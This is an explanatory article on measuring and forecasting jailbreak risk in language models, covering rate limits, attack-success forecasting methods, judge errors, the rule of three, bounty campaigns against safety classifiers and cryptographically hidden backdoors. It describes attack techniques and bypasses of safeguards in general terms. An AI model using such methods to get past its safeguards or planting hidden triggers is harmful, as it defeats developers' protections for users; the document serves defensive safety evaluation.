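A rate limit by itself only slows an attacker down. At p = 10^−4, reaching a 95% chance of success takes 30 days at 1,000 attempts a day and 300 days at 100. According to MBZUAI's article, a rate limit slows information gain in the same way, because an attacker who can make N queries an hour and learns I bits from each gains at most N × I bits an hour.

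Delay matters much more if the defender is improving the model in the meantime. Suppose a daily patch multiplies p by a factor r, and the attacker makes m attempts a day. The expected number of successes over all time is then

mp(1 + r + r² + …) = mp/(1 − r),

and the chance of ever succeeding is about 1 − exp(−mp/(1 − r)). Because this total is finite, the chance can level off well below 100%. The table starts from p = 10^−4.

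| Attempts per day | Days to a 95% chance, no patches | Chance of ever succeeding, p falls 10% a day | Chance of ever succeeding, p falls 50% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 63% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 3 | over 99.9% | 86% |

Real patches are less regular. Developers often patch a jailbreak after someone has found it. This can't prevent the first success, but it can stop people from reusing the jailbreak. A patch may also miss slight variations of the jailbreak, and p may rise again when attackers get better tools.

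Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During testing, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of requests before the next update, while a real attacker might have use for only a few answers a day. The test therefore also applies a patch after every three successful requests.

### Measuring time instead of attempts

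Clymer and colleagues put these parts together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They use time to measure the effort needed to get past safeguards, so bans, failed prompts and patches all count in the same unit. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team estimates how much time a ban should add by trying to get around the provider's identity checks.

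In the ban example, replacing 300 accounts at two hours each would add 600 hours. The 30,000 attempts would take another 500 hours at one a minute. The attacker would therefore spend most of their time replacing accounts, and a count of attempts wouldn't include that time.

The next step is to estimate how much the delay reduces harm. If someone needs r answers and can use Q a day, a model without safeguards provides them in r/Q days, and safeguards add E(r) days. The safety case assumes that the person's chance of causing harm after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards is the same as after r/Q days without them. For example, 60 answers at three a day take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the person reaches the same point after 110 days, by which time many would have given up.

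Clymer and colleagues also assume that separate misuse projects, each lasting at least two weeks, succeed or fail independently. A shared universal jailbreak would break this assumption. The estimated average harm would still be correct if each project's chance of success were correct, because averages add even when events are related. But many projects could succeed in the same month, which matters to a developer that needs time to react.

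To study that danger, they simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain numbers. It also assumes the release attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that has just become public.

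Government testers also use time as a measure. The time the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Hours of human work can't be converted precisely into a number of automated attempts. The human testing of Constitutional Classifiers involved more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Davies and colleagues' automated search made about twice as many queries for about $330, although the researchers had spent months developing it.

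## How well can a small test forecast the number of attempts needed?

A small test can often forecast the success rate at ten times as many attempts to within a few percentage points. Forecasting how many attempts it takes to reach a given rate is much harder. By that point the success rate rises very slowly with more attempts, so a small error in the forecast rate becomes a large error in the number of attempts.

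### Extending the curve

The simplest method is to fit a curve to the results of a small test and extend it. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, to the first 1,000 attempts per request and extended it to predict the success rate at 10,000. They spaced the values of N used in the fit evenly on the logarithmic axis so that the many points at large N would not dominate.

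For text prompts, the forecasts missed the measured attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. With a target of 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for audio. The forecasts were most accurate for models on which attacks had low final success rates. They consistently understated the risk for models with high final rates, which were the easiest to break.

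These errors are large compared with how much the success rate rises over that range. On the power law that passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two published rates, the success rate rises from about 62% at 1,000 attempts to 78% at 10,000, so an error of 4.4 points would be more than a quarter of the rise.

### Fitting the success probabilities

A curve for the whole collection doesn't show how many attempts succeeded for each request. Feng and colleagues use those counts in a method they call SABER.

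The naive forecast estimates each request's success probability p as k/n, where k is the number of successes in n test attempts, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^N over requests. This allows for differences between requests, but it treats every request with no successes as unbreakable. A request with a true p of 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and the naive forecast would then give it no chance of ever breaking, even though it has an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts.

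SABER assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which makes the unbroken share fall as N^(−α). Under that assumption, the chance of k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B is the Beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Multiplying these chances over all the requests gives the probability of the whole set of counts. The method picks the α and β that make this probability as large as possible. Requests that broke only once or twice in the test then help to show how many of the others are probably just out of reach.

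The most accurate version of SABER starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and uses α to extend it:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 HarmBench requests with 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request, used 100 of them, drawn at random, as the small test, and forecast ASR@1000. SABER's mean error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

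In half of the combinations, the measured rate was above 97%, which left SABER little room for error. The table gives the other six. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that an attacker adds to a request, Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite requests, and "altered text" means random alterations like those used by Hughes and colleagues.

| Attack and target | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
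|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Altered text on GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Altered text on GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Altered text on Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

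On these six, the mean error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the naive method. But SABER's forecasts, like those of the power-law fit, were usually too low: nine of the 12 were too low and only two were too high.

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't always hold. It passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the failures had too many requests that broke almost always or almost never. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of requests can never break, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't measure π well because it can't tell unbreakable requests from very hard ones.

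The forecast's accuracy depends on the number of requests as well as the number of attempts. SABER's mean error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the best estimate of α came from making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. To make a forecast, a red team with enough requests should therefore try many of them a moderate number of times each.

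### From a success rate to a number of attempts

The same formula, turned around, gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate:

N = n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target))^(1/α).

Suppose 80% of requests break within 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The unbroken share has to fall from 20% to 5%, a factor of four. If α is 0.5, this takes 100 × 4², or 1,600 attempts. If α is 0.3, it takes about 10,000. (The commentary in Feng and colleagues' paper has this backwards and associates a small α with a small number of attempts. Their formula implies the opposite.)

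The choice between those two values of α has little effect on the forecast success rate, which at 1,000 attempts is 93.7% with α = 0.5 and 90.0% with α = 0.3. But the corresponding forecasts of the number of attempts needed differ by a factor of six.

Feng and colleagues checked the formula on three combinations, with 200 attempts per request and a target of 95%. It predicted 466 attempts where the true number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223. Those are good results, but none of the true numbers was more than two and a half times the 200 attempts used in the test.

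Longer forecasts can be very uncertain. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM broke 75.2% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, and the fitted α was 0.16. By the formula, breaking 95% of requests would take about 22 million attempts, or about 3 million if α were 0.20. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, but both suggest that this attack would take an impractical number of attempts to break the remaining requests.

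### A hundredfold forecast

*Escaping Alignment* tests forecasts over a longer range, from 100 altered prompts per request to 10,000. Biroli made the forecasts with the log-normal model, whose exponent keeps growing with N, a Beta distribution, and a plain power law. The test compares the forecast and measured unbroken shares as a ratio. This is stricter than counting percentage points, because near the top of the curve a one-point error can make the forecast share twice the true one.

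With Granite Guardian as the judge, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Across all the judging rules Biroli tried, a plain power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20. The log-normal model also did better on requests left out of the fit.

A growing exponent would explain why the other two methods tend to forecast too low. If the curve steepens after the test ends, a forecast that keeps the early slope will underestimate how many requests get broken.

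However, the log-normal forecasts used three times as many attempts as the run they predicted. Biroli fitted the log-normal distribution to 300 completions of each of the 100 prompts, or 30,000 attempts per request. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve on two small models, but it doesn't show that a log-normal fit to 100 attempts per request would beat SABER on a stronger model.

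### Forecasting the best prompt

All these methods forecast the share of requests for which a jailbreak will be found. A developer may care more about a single dangerous request and want to know how effective the best of 100,000 prompts for it will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

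The forecast starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one completion of that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model has refused every time has an elicitation probability, which may be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Measuring that probability gives far more information than observing a single refusal.

The next step is to convert each probability p into a score,

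ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the far end of a graph of ln S against ψ will be close to a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = Aψ + B,

with A negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the best of n prompts, they find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, by setting S = 1/n.

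Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The test can therefore be used to predict that a larger set will contain a prompt that works about once in 60 tries, even if none of the test prompts worked in a thousand tries.

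To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. This is quick but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

Forecasts from 900 prompts for the best of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

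The expected number of attempts is 1/p, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so a tenfold error in p causes a tenfold error in the forecast. That is a large error, but a developer who has seen only refusals may have no better estimate.

The method did better in a smaller and more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the best prompt's probability of producing such an answer were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed one half.

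The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer but better prompts. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

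### Measuring a probability without waiting for a success

Extreme-value forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and small ones are slow to measure by sampling. If the probability is 10^−4, 500 completions will contain no success 95% of the time.

Wu and Hilton (2024) had already studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton estimated how often random prompts would make a model produce one chosen token if the model always picked its most likely token, so only the prompts were random. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate the chance that a randomly sampled completion is harmful, whatever its wording.

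They use importance sampling, the method behind the paraphrase estimates described earlier. They make a less safe version of the same model by weakening the internal signal that accompanies refusals, sample from that version, and then correct for the difference between the two.

Let P(x) be the probability that the real model produces completion x, let Q(x) be the probability that the unsafe version does, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

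p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over completions from the unsafe version, in which each harmful completion counts for P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful completion 20% of the time, and the real model gives each of those completions 2,000 times less often. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 100 harmful completions, each counting for 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 10^−4. The same number of samples from the real model would probably have contained no harmful completions.

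In practice, the ratios vary a great deal between completions, and a few large ones can dominate the average. A version that is too unsafe makes this worse, because it mostly writes answers that the real model would almost never give. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models similar, either by blending their token probabilities or by having the unsafe version write only the opening tokens and the real model finish the answer. With the second method, the ratio depends only on the opening. An automatic search then chooses the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

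The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 10^−4. The direct estimates used 10,000 completions per prompt, which is too few to check estimates of much smaller probabilities.

Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers and anyone who downloads an open model have them, but an outside red team usually can't use the method on a hosted model.

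Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for forecasting. If a share F of prompts have a success probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. They measured F on 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides. Predicting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

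### When the judge is wrong

A judge's small false-alarm rate becomes a large error over many attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless completions at random, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 attempts at a request that never produces a harmful completion.

Let f be the false-alarm rate, and suppose for now that the judge catches every real success. An attempt then counts as a failure only if it really failed and the judge didn't flag it by mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). After N attempts, the measured unbroken share is the true share multiplied by (1 − f)^N. The table applies a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5.

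| Attempts per request | True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 93% | practically 100% |

In a small test the error is only five points, but at 10,000 attempts every request appears to have broken when 7% have not. False alarms have the same effect on the curve as a minimum success probability, so they can produce an exponential where the real success rates follow a power law. They also make hard requests look easier, which tends to raise the fitted α and make the forecast number of attempts too low.

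Missed successes cause less error. If the judge misses a fifth of them at random, the measured p falls by a fifth and the measured number of attempts rises by a quarter, for any N.

Real judges differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. In Biroli's experiments, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of completions as harmful, and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3% of the same completions. The human check described earlier found that 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench judge's were correct, which implies false alarms on about 3.8% and 0.06% of all completions. If false alarms occurred at random, Granite Guardian would wrongly report a success for 98% of unbreakable requests within 100 attempts, and the HarmBench judge would do so for 47% within 1,000.

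Requiring both judges to agree raised the share of flagged completions that were harmful to 88%. But about 3% of the completions that both judges passed were also harmful, with an error range of 1% to 9%. Almost all completions passed, so the judges probably missed more harmful completions than they caught.

A forecast can accurately predict how often a judge will label attacks successful and still misestimate how often the model produces harmful output. When Feng and colleagues used altered text on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. This 9.6-point gap is nearly six times SABER's mean error.

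Hughes and colleagues reduced false alarms by ignoring flagged answers that had 50 words or fewer or did little more than repeat the request. They then reviewed all the remaining flags by hand. A team that can't do that can check a random sample of those flags to estimate f, then account for it in the fit by replacing each p with f + (1 − f)p.

### When later attempts are different

All these forecasts assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test, with the same requests, way of writing prompts, model and judge. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive.

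The method used to write prompts can matter more than any error in the fit. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target and the HarmBench classifier as the judge, Feng and colleagues' fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM, 0.37 for altered text and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1. Altered text broke fewer requests than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but more by the fifteenth. A red team that had tested only ADV-LLM would have forecast that 1,000 attempts per request would break 74% of requests, which is almost correct for that method. But an attacker using Jailbreak-R1 with the same number of attempts would have broken practically all of them.

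An attacker can also change the curve by extending a method the red team has already tested. Hughes and colleagues randomly altered each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a success rate of 74%. They needed 274 to reach the same rate when they also began each prompt with a long series of examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

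## What does a run of failed attempts show?

If n independent attempts all fail, the success probability p is unlikely to be much above 3/n, but it could be anywhere below that, including zero. This upper limit is looser if the attempts shared prompts, and it may not hold for an attacker who works differently from the testers.

### The rule of three

The formula that predicts how many attempts a success will take also works in reverse. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so a clean run, meaning one with no successes, would be very surprising if p were high. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out solves

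(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, taking logarithms as before gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A thousand failed attempts give a limit of 0.3%, and 10,000 give 0.03%. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n. If one attempt succeeds, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n. If the judge misses a fifth of real successes at random, n attempts with no recorded success count as only 0.8n, and the 95% limit becomes 3.75/n.

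### Why the limit is not a probability that the model is safe

The 5% in the calculation is the chance of a clean run for a given p, so a clean run does not imply a 95% chance that p is below 3/n.

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on each of 1,000 models, and every model has p = 0.4%. About 18 of them will have a clean run by luck. The rule gives each of those 18 an upper limit of 0.3%, which is below the true rate. The rule still meets its 95% guarantee, because it fails for fewer than 5% of all the models, but somebody who looks only at the clean runs will find that it failed in every one.

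To get a probability for p after the test, one has to start with a probability for p before it, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. The simplest choice treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the probability that p exceeds some value x is then

P(p > x) = (1 − x)^(n + 1).

There is now a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1). The number is almost the same as before, but this time it really is a probability for p. The same prior also gives a forecast:

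P(at least one success in the next m attempts) = m/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean attempts, the chance of at least one success is 50% in the next 10,000 and 99% in the next million.

This prior is strange for a well-defended model, though, because it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all attempts will succeed. Someone else might start with a 50% chance that p is exactly zero and a 50% chance that it is 0.001. After 3,000 clean attempts, their probability that p is zero rises to 95%. If the alternative to zero is p = 10^−5, the same 3,000 attempts raise it only to about 51%, because a model with p = 10^−5 would pass the test 97% of the time. The probability that a model is safe therefore depends heavily on which kinds of unsafe model a person considered possible before testing.

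### From the test to deployment

If 10,000 attempts all fail, p could still be 0.0003, or 300 harmful outputs per million similar attempts. The rate per conversation would be lower, because most users never ask for anything harmful. But if a service handles a billion prompts a day and one in 10,000 resembles a red-team attempt, p = 0.0003 would mean about 30 harmful outputs a day.

Angell and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful output, so the expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. In a footnote, they equate this number with 1 − (1 − p)^n, but that expression is the chance of at least one harmful output, which is 63%. The two are close only when the expected number is well below one. About 37% of days have no harmful output, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. To bring the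 95% upper limit on the chance of a harmful output down to one in a million, a red team would need 3 million failed attempts in a row, as many queries as this model answers in three days.

Because rewording can change p so much, a clean run with one prompt is also weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. For one wording of a question in the paraphrase experiment, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^−12. Ten thousand attempts with that wording would almost certainly all fail, and the limit of 0.03% would be correct for it. But the most harmful paraphrase had a probability of 0.15%, five times the limit.

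### When clean attempts share prompts

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.1%. But suppose the team wrote only 100 prompts and sampled 30 completions of each. Suppose also that the intraclass correlation is 0.3, about the average for the altered prompts that Hughes and colleagues resampled. The design effect, the factor by which shared prompts inflate the variance, is then 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 310 independent ones, so the limit rises to about 1%.

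This is an approximation because the design effect describes the variance of the results, while the rule of three depends on the chance of getting no successes. If good prompts work on about 30% of attempts and all other prompts never work, 30 completions are practically certain to produce at least one success from a good prompt. A run with no successes then means that none of the 100 prompts was good, which puts an upper limit of about 3% on the share of good prompts and 0.9% on p. If the prompts' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit on p is only about 0.45%, because more of the prompts work occasionally and would have produced a success.

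The correlation also has to be estimated from other data, since 3,000 identical failures don't show how correlated successes would be. A team with no outside estimate can count each prompt once. That gives a limit of 3%, which holds even if every prompt either always works or never does.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who write aircraft software met this problem decades ago. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this strict requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

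Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10^10 hours, so a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to establish that the failure rate is this low.

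Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system and it runs for t hours without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. If they want even odds that it will survive a million hours but can test it for only a thousand, they must already be almost that confident before the test begins.

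Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared first, leaving the rare ones, much as the requests that are easiest to jailbreak succeed first in a red-team test. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A red team that patches a model after a jailbreak therefore can't simply add its earlier failed attempts to the later ones, because the patched model is a different system.

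Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect. Butler and Finelli note that a system that handles only one input a day could pass their test in 1.3 years if each trial took a tenth of a second. Similarly, serious attempts to get a particular kind of harmful output may be rare in real use, but a red team can easily make millions of them. Establishing a limit of one in a million is therefore feasible, though making the test attempts resemble the real ones is much harder.

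### Evidence from outside the test

The usual reply is that developers rely on a track record, several layers of protection, and sometimes a mathematical proof, as well as testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of these as evidence but doubt they can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

If a developer's last ten products all met the requirement, and we start with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next will meet it is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new product is similar to the old ones. A proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system in use. For a language model, a proof would also need a precise definition of harmful output, and so far even judges disagree about that.

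Adding layers of protection can help, but how much depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But in experiments with separately written versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can check for independence at such low failure rates, because that would take the same impossibly long test.

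Filters for language models can differ in how they work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, which reads a model's internal signals, with separate classifier models that read the text. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. These results are a good reason to combine the two filters, but they don't justify multiplying their failure rates, which would require the failures to be independent.

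Language models also produce token probabilities, which the forecasting methods described earlier can use to estimate risks that a clean run can't measure. Flight software provided no such evidence. An engineer can overload a bridge to see how much strength it has in reserve, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no equivalent for software, where a tiny change in the input can turn a correct answer into a failure. The evidence from token probabilities is probably the most convincing reply, though it still depends on a test that resembles real use.

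### Campaigns that found little or nothing

Anthropic has published the effort and findings of several campaigns against its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite rewards of up to $15,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 1.6% per participant, or one success per 1,000 hours of work. Both limits apply only to people of similar skill who make a similar effort.

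A public demonstration followed, with an updated system and eight questions. No participant got through all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them with the universal jailbreak mentioned earlier. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been 0.7%. The success rate had almost certainly risen, so a limit on it based on the first five days would have been a poor guide to the sixth. Participants had had time to learn, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day.

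Cunningham and colleagues report later campaigns against four versions of the classifiers. They count high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column extends the rule of three to campaigns with some successes.

| Version | Queries | Vulnerabilities found | Found per 100,000 queries | 95% upper limit per 100,000 |
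|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The production version had the lowest discovery rate but not the lowest upper limit, because it received the fewest queries. The chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries would be 12% if it were only as good as the last generation, and 48% if it were only as good as the two-stage version. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that it is the strongest of the four.

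Even these limits are too tight, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. The one vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, and most of the queries in a search like that are steps towards a single result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for this version in over 1,700 hours. By the rule of three, the rate of finding one could still be as high as about one per 580 hours.

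Such a limit can mislead when it is applied to a different group of attackers. The 569,000 queries to the two-stage version also produced no universal jailbreak, which would put the limit at about one in 190,000 queries. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The limit may well have been right for the bounty's participants.

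FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran a more uniform test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 random recipes and 500 chosen by an expert. They called a recipe universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 random recipes and 385 expert ones were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random recipes and 231 expert ones were. No recipe was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

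For those two models, the limit from the random recipes is 0.3%. But the techniques can form more than 100 million valid recipes, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 universal ones could remain. The 500 expert recipes give a looser limit of 0.6%, but their failure is arguably stronger evidence, because expert recipes worked at least twelve times as often as random ones on the models that did break. However, one person chose all 500, so they may leave out kinds of recipes that person overlooked.

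The judge was also strict, missing 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a human check. If it missed them at random, a recipe that actually worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The test also left out adaptive attacks, which tend to do best against strong defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model with FAR.AI's tools would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists, and calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

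A large reward can't replace these counts. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that the prize for a universal jailbreak would rise from $25,000 to $50,000, but even if nobody claimed it, that result would be hard to interpret unless we knew how many people had tried and for how long.

### A trigger that testing cannot find

Someone training a model could plant a harmful behaviour in it and use cryptography to hide the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use digital signatures to do this for classifiers. The altered model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the planter wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can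 only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find any input that triggers the backdoor.

A simpler trigger would be a secret string of 128 random bits. A random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. A billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had roughly a one in a trillion chance of success. The birthday bound doesn't reduce the work to 2^64 guesses, because the trigger is a fixed target. Learning from failures doesn't help either, because a guess with 127 correct bits gets the same reply as one with none.

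The rule of three remains correct here, since random attempts have a success probability below 3/n, but a person with the key succeeds every time. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor before a billion clean attempts should still think so afterwards, because a model with the backdoor would be as likely to pass the test as one without it.

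## What do repeated findings say about the jailbreaks still unfound?

If a red team keeps finding the same few jailbreaks, there are probably not many others that it could easily find, but if nearly every jailbreak it finds is new, many more probably remain. The team can estimate the total number of jailbreaks from how many pairs of its findings match, as in the birthday problem. This estimate tends to be too low because some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others.

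### Counting matches among successes

Many successful attempts can exploit the same flaw, which here means an underlying weakness such as a tendency to answer harmful requests when they are part of a story. Two successes match if they exploit the same flaw.

Suppose a model has M flaws and each success is equally likely to exploit any of them. Two successes then match with probability 1/M. Since s successes form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of matching pairs is s(s − 1)/(2M). If the team observes c matching pairs, it can put c in place of the expected number and solve for M:

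M ≈ s(s − 1)/(2c).

Forty successes form 780 pairs. If six of those pairs match, the estimate is 780/6, or 130 flaws. (A flaw found three times counts as three matching pairs.) With only six matches, the 95% range for M is wide, from about 60 to 350.

A team whose 40 jailbreaks are all different can be fairly confident that there are at least 260 flaws, if each flaw is equally likely to be found. With M flaws, the chance that none of the 780 pairs of jailbreaks match is about e^(−780/M), which is below 5% if M is less than 260.

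With M flaws, the first repeat comes after about 1.25√M successes on average, which is 125 successes for 10,000 flaws. This figure includes only successful attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the team needs about 125,000 attempts in total.

Stopping at the first repeat is also unwise. With 10,000 flaws, that repeat could easily come as early as the 23rd success or as late as the 270th, and the resulting estimates of M would range from about 300 to 47,000.

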